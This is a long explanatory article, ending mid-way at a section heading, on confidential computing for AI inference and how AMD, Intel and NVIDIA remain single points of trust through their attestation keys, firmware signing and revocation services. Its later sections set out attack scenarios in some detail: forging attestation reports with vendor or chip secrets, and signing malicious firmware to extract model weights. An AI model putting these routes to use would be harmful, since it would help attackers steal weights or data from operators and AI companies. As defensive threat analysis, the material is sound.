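# Chipmakers as Single Points of Trust in Confidential Computing

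## Why does confidential computing depend on trusting a chipmaker?

Confidential computing is a set of technologies for protecting data while a computer is processing it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor has to work on the actual values, which leaves them readable in memory. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes this problem for the prompts that people send to AI models. Confidential computing runs the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor's memory and execution that the hardware isolates from the operating system and the people who run the server. The hardware also issues a signed report of what is running there, which customers can check remotely. Both the isolation and the signature come from the company that made the chip, usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

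### What the operator of a rented server can read

An AI company that puts a proprietary model on someone else's servers risks losing it, because anyone who copies its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, has the model. There are commercial reasons to take that risk, such as serving customers who want to process their data on machines they control. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI processors, has published a design that lets these customers do so while the model's developer keeps the weights secret from them. In October 2026 it launched a version for dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, under the name Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report.

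A rented server is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The server's operator controls the hypervisor, the program that runs and separates these machines. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), a fully privileged hypervisor can read and write any region of memory, pause a machine, copy its state, and decide which physical memory it gets. An administrator with those powers could copy the model with one memory dump taken while it is loaded. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells hosted models, acknowledges in its *Security Model* that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, but these apply to staff and don't stop an intruder who gains an administrator's rights from reading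 the memory.

Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, could in principle keep a model's weights encrypted during inference, the running of a trained model. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So something on the operator's premises has to hold the weights in readable form.

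### From launch to the release of the key

The AI company encrypts the weights before sending them to the operator and keeps the key. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the operator receives the encrypted weights and an image of the virtual machine that will run them. The operator then starts that image as a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a TEE.

In AMD's version of the technology, SEV-SNP, a security coprocessor, which is a small separate processor inside the chip, then generates a random encryption key for this one virtual machine. Encryption engines in the memory controller use the key to encrypt everything the chip sends to the memory modules and decrypt it on the way back. The data is readable only inside the chip, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets ciphertext. Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from putting back an old copy of some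 memory or swapping one piece for another, so SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which machine owns each page of memory and at what address the page belongs. A mismatch triggers a fault. Intel's equivalent, TDX, follows the same plan with different names and firmware details.

While the machine loads, the coprocessor measures it. A measurement is a hash, a short fixed-length number computed from data in such a way that changing a single byte changes the result. Asad and colleagues describe how SEV-SNP folds each page into a running total:

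new digest = SHA-384 (old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its access permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because every step includes the previous result, the final hash depends on the exact pages and the order they arrived in. It covers only the initial state, so it doesn't reflect programs that the machine fetches later unless the measured code checks them.

Remote attestation sends this number to the AI company. It relies on a digital signature, which the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The coprocessor signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies. Those bytes typically include a hash that covers both a new public key belonging to the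 machine and a random number from the checker. The random number shows that the report is new.

A signature is of little use until the checker knows whose key made it. The checker learns this from certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates form a chain in which the chipmaker's root key signs the certificate for a lower key, and that key signs the certificate for the individual chip's key. The root certificate is signed with the root key itself, so the checker must already have a copy of it.

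A verifier examines the report, and a relying party decides how to act on it. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial cloud offerings, also uses these standard terms. The verifier follows the certificates up to the root, confirms that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough, and compares the measurement with the expected value. The AI company's key service releases the key to the weights only after these checks pass. It encrypts that key with the public key from the report, so that only the machine that produced the report can decrypt it.

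AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips, so the protection has to cover them too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined NVIDIA's system on its H100 GPU. The system needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. The model's weights are in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. Sources disagree on whether the later Blackwell generation changed this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) says both generations control access to GPU memory but do not encrypt it.

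In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran the whole sequence with a commercial model. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud, using private test prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The setup hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Because Google owned both the model and the cloud, the evaluators' protection from Google depended on software, which they could check, and chips, which they could not.

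### Where the checking stops

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer supplies to run a chip's internal processors. The lowest layer is the hardware root of trust, which consists of circuits, the first code to run and built-in secrets. Everything else depends on this layer, and there is nothing beneath it to check it.

Trask and colleagues build the upper layers from public source code so that anyone can compile the same source, get the same measurement and know which code it represents. This doesn't work for the processor's microcode and the coprocessor's firmware, which are closed. For those they trust Intel or AMD, which they call unavoidable because the same vendor's root of trust signs the attestation anyway.

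An operator could write a program that imitates a confidential virtual machine perfectly, down to the format of its reports. To a remote observer, the only difference would be that the imitation lacks a private key certified by the chipmaker. Even if all the firmware were published, the AI company would still have to take the chipmaker's word that the certified key exists only inside a real chip. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the chipmaker itself knows the signing key or the secret that generates it.

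### Who drops out and who stays

Confidential computing shrinks the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the security promise. The table follows the division in Asad and colleagues and adds the foundry from the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

| Party | Position once the model runs in a confidential virtual machine |
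|---|---|
| Hypervisor, host operating system, the operator's administrators | Out. They see ciphertext, though they can still switch the machine off |
| Other tenants of the same server | Out. Even a tenant who takes over the hypervisor finds encrypted memory |
| Disks and networks | Out, provided the software inside encrypts what it sends |
| Chip designer | In. A backdoor in the circuits defeats every layer above |
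| Foundry, the factory that makes the chip | In. It may be able to copy the secrets stored in the hardware |
| Signer of the firmware | In. The chip accepts what carries this signature |
| Whoever physically holds the server | In. Taps on the memory bus and similar attacks can break the protection |
| Authors of the software inside | In. Attestation identifies code and does not judge it |

The physical host is awkward to classify because it is normally the same company as the operator. According to Asad and colleagues, the model treats that company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but relies on it not to attack the chip.

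In practice, the operator often keeps some control over the trusted environment as well. Eisoldt and colleagues found in 2025 that all the major cloud providers controlled critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervened in the attestation process. ANSSI reached a similar conclusion about the first code that runs in a cloud provider's confidential virtual machines. This is a flaw in current products, and customers with dedicated hardware can already avoid much of it. However, no choice of hosting removes the dependence on the chipmaker.

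Asad and colleagues describe the tradeoff as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". They think it is a good one because the assumptions are few and public, and a failure would be a single well-defined event, whereas in an ordinary cloud any of a large number of people might misbehave. NVIDIA goes further in its marketing and uses the phrase "zero trust", for instance in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The primer rightly rejects that phrase for SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sorts seven parties, from model provider to end user, by what others must trust them for, but it has no row for the chipmaker.

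Customers of ordinary clouds also trust the chipmaker, since a backdoored processor would compromise them just as well, but confidential computing makes more depend on that trust. An AI company that would never have put its weights on a stranger's server now does so because of a chipmaker's signature. The chipmaker's other customers rely on its signature too, so a single well-defined event could affect all of them at once. Trask and colleagues point out that the closed firmware is identical for every user, which prevents an operator from tailoring it to a victim, but this does not restrain the company that signs the firmware.

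### Dishonest, coerced or breached

A dishonest vendor could build in a backdoor or certify keys that no genuine chip holds. It has strong business reasons not to, and the case for confidential computing openly depends on those reasons. Trask and colleagues say that a user must believe the cloud provider and the manufacturer have too little incentive to collude.

A vendor's incentives are a weaker reason to trust it when a government coerces it, since even a well-meaning and careful company can receive an order that it may not disclose. ANSSI therefore puts attackers with great power to coerce suppliers in the same class as the manufacturer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a spy agency and a manufacturer could together issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, and says that nothing in the protocol prevents this. It adds that they might not be able to decrypt a genuine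 TEE that was already running. That limit gives an AI company little protection, because the company sends the key to its weights to any machine that passes the check, including a fake one.

Confidential computing can also fail through a breach or a mistake, without any bad intent by the vendor. As examples of breaches, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the theft of an attestation signing key and tampering with a supplier's source code by intruders. A design error can be as bad. In the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors left old data in a register, which let an attacker using only software extract secrets and forge attestations.

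If firmware contains a mistake, the vendor can issue a patch, and verifiers can refuse reports from older versions. This works only if the vendor is acting in the customer's interest, because a vendor that planted the flaw, willingly or under orders, also signs the new version. Outside inspection of the firmware may catch errors and planted code, but it will not reveal that a key has been copied. A relying party cannot use the report to tell these cases apart, because a signature forged with the right key verifies exactly like a real one.

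### The companies behind an AI server

For processors, the choice is mostly between Intel and AMD. Arm, which designs processors for other firms to build, has an equivalent in its Confidential Compute Architecture, and Amazon's cloud has its own Nitro system, so Amazon is both the cloud provider and the vendor. There is even less choice among AI accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* found in September 2025 that NVIDIA's was the only accelerator TEE entering the market at large scale, and NVIDIA's Rubin chips now include a third generation of it.

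According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the company's encrypted hosting service uses a confidential virtual machine such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, adds GPU protection, and uses Intel's verification service to check the attestations. When the processor is also Intel's, Intel makes the chip, certifies its keys and checks its attestations.

An AI server therefore produces two pieces of evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes them for an Intel machine as a TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that whoever compromises the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The GPU itself holds the weights in readable form. The AI company therefore needs both NVIDIA and the CPU vendor, Intel or AMD, to be sound, because a failure at either can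 expose the model.

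## Which keys and services do chipmakers control?

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each arrange their keys in a hierarchy that runs from a secret inside the chip up to a root certificate. They also sign the firmware that uses these keys and announce which chips and versions are still acceptable. The vendors differ in what they know about the chip's secret and in how often a relying party has to contact them.

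### AMD: from the fuses to the root certificate

An AMD server processor contains fuses, tiny elements that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. They hold a secret unique to that chip. The security coprocessor does not sign reports with this secret directly. It feeds it into a key derivation function (KDF), a one-way calculation that turns one secret into another, along with the version numbers of the firmware. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a conference presentation for AMD, gives the inputs:

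VCEK = KDF (chip secret, boot loader version, coprocessor operating system version, SEV-SNP firmware version, microcode version)

The result is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), the private key that signs the chip's attestation reports. A firmware update that raises any of these numbers gives the chip a new VCEK. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), firmware can compute the VCEK for its own version and all earlier ones, which lets it carry old secrets across an update. It cannot compute the key for a later version, so a chip running flawed firmware should not be able to sign as if it were patched.

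Two more keys link the VCEK to AMD. The AMD SEV Key (ASK) signs the VCEK's certificate, and the AMD Root Key (ARK) signs the ASK's. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives most processor families, including Milan, Genoa and Turin, their own root. Root and ASK certificates are valid for 25 years, and VCEK certificates for seven. Asad and colleagues advise building a copy of the root certificate into the verifier, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one with a fake.

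AMD distributes the certificates through its Key Distribution System (KDS), a group of servers and hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them). A client sends a chip's identifier and a set of version numbers to a web address, and the KDS creates the certificate in response. According to AMD's *SEV KM API Specification*, written in 2020 for the previous generation of the technology, the KDS also holds the private halves of the root and signing keys.

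AMD does not say outright whether it keeps the chip secrets, but its documents strongly suggest that it does. The KDS issues certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet, so that customers can store them ahead of an update. No chip has ever generated the keys in those certificates, so AMD must be able to calculate them itself, which requires the chip's secret or something computed from it. With an ordinary KDF, AMD would have to compute the private key before it could derive the public key. Asad and colleagues write that a VCEK can be computed only from the fused secrets and that no software can reach those secrets. This may describe the chip's design, but it leaves out AMD's own servers.

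### The cloud provider's variant

A report signed with a VCEK identifies the individual processor, which some cloud providers don't want to reveal. AMD created the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) for them, which is derived from a seed held by AMD rather than a secret in the chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes the seed as a 256-bit value, unique to each combination of cloud provider and processor family.

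The provider requests VLEK material from the KDS for a particular machine and firmware version. The KDS computes the material from the seed and encrypts it with a transport key derived from a secret unique to the chip. The provider then loads the encrypted package into the processor, whose firmware can decrypt it and sign reports with the resulting key. This procedure is more evidence that AMD keeps some chip-specific secret, since otherwise it could not prepare a package that only one chip can open.

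The VLEK's certificate names the provider and omits the chip's identifier. A separate intermediate key signs it, under the same root. The provider's hypervisor can also block a virtual machine from using the VCEK, leaving only the VLEK. According to a programming library's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a request for a VLEK certificate must include a secret belonging to the provider, so a customer normally has to get the certificate from the provider. The customer can still check AMD's signature on it.

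Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equivalent as proof of genuine hardware. That is reasonable while the keys stay secret, but a leaked VLEK affects more machines. AMD defines the VLEK as unique to a provider and a firmware version, so the provider's machines of the same family and version share it, and a copy taken from one could sign for the others. The VLEK's advantage is that its certificate names the provider, which ties the machine to a known company. Owner-issued certificates are meant to do the same without AMD.

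### Intel: two secrets and a chain of enclaves

Intel's TDX relies on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects pieces of programs, called enclaves. A TDX virtual machine cannot itself produce a report that outsiders can check, so Intel-signed enclaves running elsewhere on the same server produce one for it. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a report by the Greek security company CENSUS, traces the keys in a test that combined TDX with an NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud.

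During manufacture, Intel sets two secrets in each processor's fuses. The root provisioning key lets Intel recognise the processor later, and according to CENSUS, Intel keeps a copy in a hardware security module. The root seal key protects data that only this processor should be able to read, and Intel keeps no copy. An answer on Intel's forum confirms that Intel does not keep the seal key and adds that Intel itself manufactures the processors. The fuses hold both secrets encrypted with a key that all processors of the same design share.

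An attestation then proceeds as follows:

1. The virtual machine asks the processor for a local report with its measurements and 64 bytes of its own choosing. Only software on the same server can check this report.
2. The quoting enclave derives an attestation key from the root seal key. With it, the enclave signs a quote, a version of the report that outsiders can check.
3. Another enclave certifies the attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which belongs to this processor.
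4. Intel's Provisioning Certification Service supplies the certificate for the PCK. It finds the processor's record through an identifier that the processor derives from the root provisioning key and encrypts for Intel.
5. An intermediate Intel authority signs the PCK's certificate, and Intel's root certificate authority signs the intermediate's.

Servers with more than one processor must also be registered with Intel. Intel's service checks that the server is genuine and stores the server's provisioning keys. It later uses them to derive the public keys it certifies.

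Intel has access to the private half of the PCK. CENSUS writes that only Intel does, but the enclave in the third step must also have access, because it signs with the key on the server. If Intel discards the root seal key, it cannot calculate the attestation key that a given quoting enclave uses. However, it could use the PCK to certify a different attestation key, and the certificate chain would look just as valid. CENSUS notices this and advises customers to check the measurements themselves. That protects them against careless checking by someone else's verifier, but not against a forged quote, because the forger also chooses the measurements.

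### NVIDIA: a device key and a list of expected values

Each NVIDIA GPU that supports confidential computing has its own identity key. NVIDIA certifies the public half through a certificate chain that ends at its own root, and the GPU signs its reports with the private half. CENSUS found that these reports cover the GPU's startup firmware, its fuse settings and the firmware that the driver loads into it.

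A verifier needs to know what those measurements should be. NVIDIA publishes the expected values, known as reference measurements, in signed files for each version of the driver and the startup firmware. It also runs an online service for checking whether a certificate is still valid. A customer can run NVIDIA's open-source verifier, which fetches this information and makes the comparison. Alternatively, the customer can send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it and returns a signed token with the result.

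The GPU's report shows which firmware the GPU is running, but CENSUS points out that it does not show whether the driver that loaded the firmware is trustworthy. The driver runs in the confidential virtual machine and helps set up the encrypted connection to the GPU, so a malicious driver could undermine both. Only evidence from the processor's side can rule out a malicious driver.

### Which secrets the vendors hold

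| Secret | Where it comes from | Does the vendor keep a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD chip secret | Manufacture | AMD does not say, but its services need the secret or something derived from it |
| AMD root and signing keys | AMD | Yes, in the KDS, according to AMD in 2020 |
| VLEK seed | AMD's KDS | Yes, according to AMD |
| Intel root provisioning key | Manufacture | Yes, according to CENSUS |
| Intel root seal key | Manufacture | No, according to the reply to essencejay |
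| Intel attestation key | The quoting enclave on the server | Not if Intel lacks the root seal key |
| NVIDIA device key | Manufacture | Not established |

Nobody outside the companies can confirm the entries in the last column. A certificate proves that the vendor recognised a public key, but it would look the same whether or not a copy of the private key had left the factory. The entries on AMD's VLEK seed and Intel's provisioning key are the most believable, because the companies admit to holding these secrets and the systems could not work otherwise. Intel's denial that it holds the root seal key is plausible, since its attestation service does not need that key, but it is still unverified.

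### Certifying chips, signing firmware, declaring what is valid

Chipmakers decide, through certification, which keys count as belonging to genuine chips. To do this, they use root keys, the intermediate keys below them, and records that link each chip's identifier to its secret. Once AMD has issued a VCEK certificate, anyone can store it and use it for years without contacting AMD again.

Vendors also hold separate keys for signing firmware, which give them a different power. AMD's coprocessor, Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs accept security firmware only if their maker has signed it. That firmware handles the attestation keys and reports the measurements, so its signer can change what a genuine chip reports without touching the certificates. AMD's reports identify this firmware by version numbers AMD assigns. Two firmware images with the same numbers would produce the same VCEK, so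 a relying party could not tell from the key which one was running. Intel's quotes include a hash of the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, but when CENSUS ran its test in April 2025, Intel offered outsiders no way to rebuild the module and confirm the hash.

Vendors also declare which chips and versions are still valid. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates for each processor family and raises the version number when it fixes a security flaw. The relying party must then choose the lowest version it will accept. Intel goes further and publishes signed ratings for each combination of firmware versions, which its Trust Authority passes on to customers. This saves them from following every security bulletin, but it also gives Intel influence over machines it doesn't own. When Intel marks a version as out of date, customers who follow the rating will refuse a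 server until its operator installs new firmware, which also comes from Intel. NVIDIA has similar influence through its reference measurements and revocation service.

### Checking a report yourself or asking the vendor

Intel's first attestation scheme for SGX left customers heavily dependent on the company, because Intel ran the free Attestation Service that confirmed whether an enclave was genuine. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) explains that signatures in this scheme identify only a group of processors, which conceals the one that signed. Intel later added a second system for servers, which lets third parties do the checking. According to *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of Sharemind's manual for a secure-computing product, customers using this system occasionally download certificates and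 other data from Intel, then check quotes without a live connection.

Intel now also sells a verification service called Trust Authority. The customer uploads a quote and an access key, and receives a signed token containing the measurements and Intel's assessment. CENSUS tried both this service and local verification and found the service simpler. The customer must still verify the token's signature, check that the random number is the one it sent, and compare the measurements with the values it expects.

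Using Intel's Trust Authority to check an Intel server doesn't require trusting another company, because Intel already certifies the chip. But the service is another system that can fail, and it lets Intel see which customer is checking which machine. Using it to check an AMD server would mean trusting Intel as well as AMD, even though Intel had no part in the hardware.

Relying parties can check evidence themselves with open-source verifiers such as Trustee, part of the Confidential Containers project, but this makes them only partly independent of chipmakers. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the endorsements such a verifier needs for hardware evidence typically still come from the manufacturer. Local verification also carries risks, because a verifier needs separate code for each platform, and that code has to process files that an attacker may have written.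 In the existing verifiers examined in the paper, a bug in one platform's code could compromise the checks for all the others. The paper's remedy is to run each platform's code in a sandbox, which limits the damage, although somebody still has to write and sign that code.

### If a service goes down or refuses a customer

A confidential virtual machine that is already running keeps running during an outage at the chipmaker, because the chip encrypts the machine's memory without outside help and the machine already has the key to the model. The outage causes problems when the machine restarts or a new machine requests the key.

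If AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS) went down, stored certificates would allow much of the verification to continue. Powell describes how a server's host system can keep the certificates and deliver them with each report. A new processor, or a firmware version for which nobody has fetched a certificate, would have to wait until the KDS returned. The list of revoked certificates would also go stale, and the relying party would have to choose between accepting an old list and rejecting every report. The IETF wiki's *AMD Key Distribution Service* notes that the KDS has a single web address for the whole world, so there is no regional alternative.

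Unlike an outage, a refusal requires the vendor to know whom it is refusing. AMD's interface for VCEK certificates requires no account, so if AMD blocked a customer's network, somebody else could fetch the certificate and pass it on, and it would still be valid. AMD could more easily refuse a particular chip, by not issuing certificates for its identifier or by revoking them. It has more direct control over VLEKs, because only enrolled cloud providers receive them. A provider that AMD cut off could keep using the keys it had loaded, but after the next firmware update it would probably have to fall back on VCEKs.

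Intel requires a subscription to request PCK certificates and an access key to use Trust Authority. A customer without access to Trust Authority can verify quotes locally. An operator that cannot get PCK certificates is worse off, because nobody outside will accept its quotes. NVIDIA's customers can also do without NRAS, but they need new reference measurements for each new driver and recent revocation status. A vendor that withheld these could prevent customers from moving to new configurations while leaving old ones working.

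### One request for a model's key

Suppose an AI company sends an encrypted model to a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The confidential virtual machine starts and requests the decryption key from the company's key service. The company runs its own verifier and checks everything locally.

As in any attestation, the AMD coprocessor's report covers the key service's random number and the virtual machine's new public key. The virtual machine also gets a report from the GPU. In CENSUS's test on an Intel machine, the GPU evidence travelled over an encrypted connection whose certificate the processor's report had already covered, and the same arrangement works here. The verifier then needs the following:

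| What the verifier relies on | Whose key signs it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the AMD SEV Key | AMD's root key | KDS or a stored copy |
| Certificate for the chip's VCEK | AMD SEV Key | KDS or a stored copy |
| AMD's list of revoked certificates | AMD's root key | KDS |
| Report on the virtual machine | The processor's VCEK | The server |
| Certificates for the GPU's key | NVIDIA's root and intermediate keys | The GPU |
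| Answers on whether those certificates are valid | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's revocation service |
| Report on the GPU | The GPU's own key | The server |
| Expected values for the driver and startup firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's reference service |
| Proof that the virtual machine holds its new private key | The virtual machine | The encrypted connection |

The processor has already checked AMD's signature on its firmware, and the GPU has checked NVIDIA's. The verifier depends on both checks but never receives the signatures, only the resulting versions or measurements. If the company used NRAS, a token signed by NVIDIA would replace the company's own checks of the GPU evidence. If the verifier ran separately from the key service, it would also sign its result.

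The AI company must itself supply trusted copies of both vendors' root certificates, the expected measurement of its virtual machine, and the oldest firmware version it will accept. The measurement is especially important in this combination because no signature from either vendor covers both the virtual machine and the GPU. The software inside the virtual machine has to connect the two by contacting the right GPU, checking its report, and refusing to load the model if something is wrong. The company's only evidence that the software will do this is that the AMD report on the virtual machine contains the expected measurement.

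Every signature in the table comes from AMD, NVIDIA or one of their chips, except the proof of the virtual machine's new key.

### When the cloud provider is the root

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers attestation without a chipmaker's signature. It designed the hardware and hypervisor of its Nitro system. A customer can split off part of a virtual machine as a Nitro enclave, an isolated machine that even the customer's own administrators cannot log in to. The Nitro hypervisor measures the enclave and issues a signed attestation document, whose certificate chain leads to a root that belongs to AWS. AWS's key management service can check the document and release a key only to an enclave with the right measurement.

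AWS decides which machines are genuine, signs the software that isolates them, and determines what is still valid. Neither Intel's nor AMD's attestation keys are involved, and an outage at AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS) would have no effect. The processor may still come from either company, though, and a backdoor in it would still be dangerous.

AWS also offers virtual machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, for which AMD is the root of trust. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes how customers with a dedicated server fetch the VCEK's certificate from AMD's KDS and follow the chain to AMD's root key. An AI company needs this option if it wants evidence about AWS from a source other than AWS. A Nitro attestation can still protect the company from other tenants, its own staff and perhaps a single dishonest AWS employee, but not from AWS as a whole, because AWS both operates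 the servers and holds the root key.

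## What could someone with a chipmaker's keys do?

Someone who controlled a chipmaker's keys could forge evidence about a server, change the firmware on a real one, or stop a server from proving anything. The attacker could be the chipmaker, a single employee, a thief or a government. Most of these attacks also need help from whoever runs the server, and some are much easier to notice than others.

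| Power | What else the attacker needs | What it gives | Can it single out one victim? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a fake chip whose secrets the attacker knows | The operator's help or control of the network, so that the victim contacts the impostor | Forged reports, and any secrets the victim sends afterwards | Yes | A certificate for a chip that nobody made |
| Derive a real chip's attestation key from a retained secret | The same | The same, and possibly sealed data on AMD chips | Yes | Almost none, though one chip may appear in two places |
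| Sign altered firmware or microcode | Someone to install it on the victim's server | Everything the server processes while the firmware is running | Yes | A file with the vendor's signature |
| Declare a vulnerable version healthy | Control of the host and a working exploit | Whatever the exploit gives | Rarely, since customers normally see the same rating | A public statement that looks like a slow patch |
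| Revoke or refuse to certify a customer's chips | Nothing | Denial of service | Yes, by chip or by cloud provider | The victim notices at the next attestation |

One key can confer more than one of these powers. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) found that in the first three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, the coprocessor checks its operating system at startup with the same AMD root key that anchors the attestation certificates. On those chips, whoever holds the root key can both certify fake chips and sign firmware for real ones.

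### Forging reports

The attacker can certify a fake chip by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer, making up a chip identifier, and signing a certificate with the AMD SEV Key or Intel's intermediate key. A program can then issue reports with any measurement and firmware version. A verifier will accept the forgery if it trusts whatever certificates the server delivers, but one that fetches them from AMD's KDS, as Asad and colleagues describe, should find no certificate for the invented chip. That would stop a thief who has only the signing key, but not an insider who can also change the KDS's records.

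A retained chip secret avoids this problem, because AMD already recognises the real chip. Buhren and colleagues worked out how AMD's Milan processors combine the secret with the firmware versions. For each component, the chip hashes the secret repeatedly:

number of hashes = 255 − version number

Firmware can compute keys for older versions but not for newer ones, because a hash can't be reversed. The original secret corresponds to version 255, the top of the chain. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that someone who has this secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so an update does not lock the attacker out. Relying parties would have to reject the chip itself. The paper also describes the VCEK as the secure channel through which a VLEK reaches the chip, so the secret might expose the provider's shared VLEK too.

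An attacker with Intel's root provisioning key could derive the PCK and use it to certify an attestation key of their choosing. Heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key, so outsiders rely on older documents to learn how Intel stores it. Servers with several processors generate shared keys on site and send them, encrypted, to a registration service. According to Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*, the operator can let Intel store these keys or have Intel delete them after producing a certificate. The certificate records which option applies. Deleting the keys leaves less for a later thief to take, but a relying party has only Intel's word that it deleted them.

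An attacker with Intel's enclave-signing key might not need Intel's records. According to Sharemind, only an enclave signed by Intel can derive the PCK on the chip, and users trust Intel not to release one that misuses the key. A malicious enclave with Intel's signature could derive the key and send it to the attacker.

Some programs also save sealed data, encrypted with a key they can recreate only on the same platform. AMD supports sealing keys tied to the VCEK or the VLEK, according to documentation by enclaive, a confidential computing company. Someone with the underlying secret and a copy of the disk could probably recompute such a key. Intel's chips use the root seal key for sealing, and Intel says it erases that key from its systems after manufacture. Intel also says that on servers with several processors, the shared platform key alone is not enough to unseal an enclave's data.

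### Why a forged report does not open a running machine

An attacker can use a forged report to trick a relying party into sending secrets to an impostor, but the forgery does not affect a confidential virtual machine already running elsewhere. The chip does not use its attestation secret to generate the random key that encrypts that machine's memory, and the private key for the machine's network connections exists only in that encrypted memory. An attacker who steals AMD's chip secrets therefore cannot use them to read the memory or to decrypt old network traffic protected by temporary keys.

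Migration, the transfer of a running virtual machine to another server, is an exception. With SEV-SNP, an owner can appoint a migration agent, a separate virtual machine that handles the transfer and receives the key to the exported memory. Buhren and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a forged report to trick the owner into accepting a malicious agent, which could then decrypt that memory. An owner who does not use an agent avoids this risk.

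The limit protects a model's weights less than it protects data that arrives over time. Suppose an operator has an AI company's encrypted model on an AMD server with an NVIDIA GPU, and an accomplice has the AMD chip's secret. The operator also has the virtual machine's image, so it can compute the measurement the company expects. It writes a program that requests the decryption key from the company's key service. The program puts that measurement, the service's random number and its own public key into a forged AMD report, and attaches a genuine report from a real GPU. The operator doesn't need an NVIDIA key, because only software links the GPU to the supposed virtual machine, and the forged report falsely confirms that this software is present. The key service releases the key, and the operator decrypts its copy of the weights.

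Any genuine virtual machine running the model is still secure, but it contains the same weights, so its security no longer helps the company. With a chatbot, by contrast, an impostor gets only the prompts sent after it takes over.

Releasing the key only when a machine starts also adds little protection. Asad and colleagues note that the hypervisor can terminate a virtual machine at any time, so the operator can force a restart and use the impostor to request the key. The company could require a person to approve each restart, but that person would see a report that looked correct.

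### Malicious firmware reaches further

Someone with a chipmaker's signing key could sign malicious firmware that runs on a genuine machine. AMD's SEV technology includes debugging commands that decrypt a virtual machine's memory, and the firmware normally allows them only if the virtual machine's owner has agreed. Buhren and colleagues altered the firmware on a second-generation EPYC server, which used an earlier version of SEV, so that it ignored the owner's choice. The virtual machine's measurement does not cover this firmware, so attestation reports would still verify. The researchers had to defeat the chip's startup check to load their version, but someone with AMD's signing key would only have to get it installed.

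In the same scenario, the AI company's key service would now be communicating with its real virtual machine on a real AMD chip. The service would release the key, the virtual machine would decrypt the weights to load them onto the GPU, and the operator could copy them from memory. The operator could also read later prompts and answers as they passed through the virtual machine.

The attack may even work on a virtual machine that started under good firmware. Shen and Qin describe two ways to update an AMD server. The operator can change the image in the motherboard's flash memory and restart, or load new firmware and microcode while the system is running. In principle, the operator could use the second method to load a signed malicious update after the company had completed its checks.

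A vendor could carry out the attack without the operator's knowledge by hiding the malicious change in an ordinary update and making it act only on the chip with a particular identifier. The vendor would still need a way to get the stolen data out of the data centre, and every other customer would also receive the update and might examine it.

An attacker could also use NVIDIA's certification keys to forge a certificate for a fake GPU, then have the operator connect that GPU to the genuine virtual machine. The virtual machine would accept the forged certificate and send the model's weights to the fake GPU. This attack needs control of the host, because the hypervisor decides which devices the virtual machine can reach.

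### False ratings and refusals

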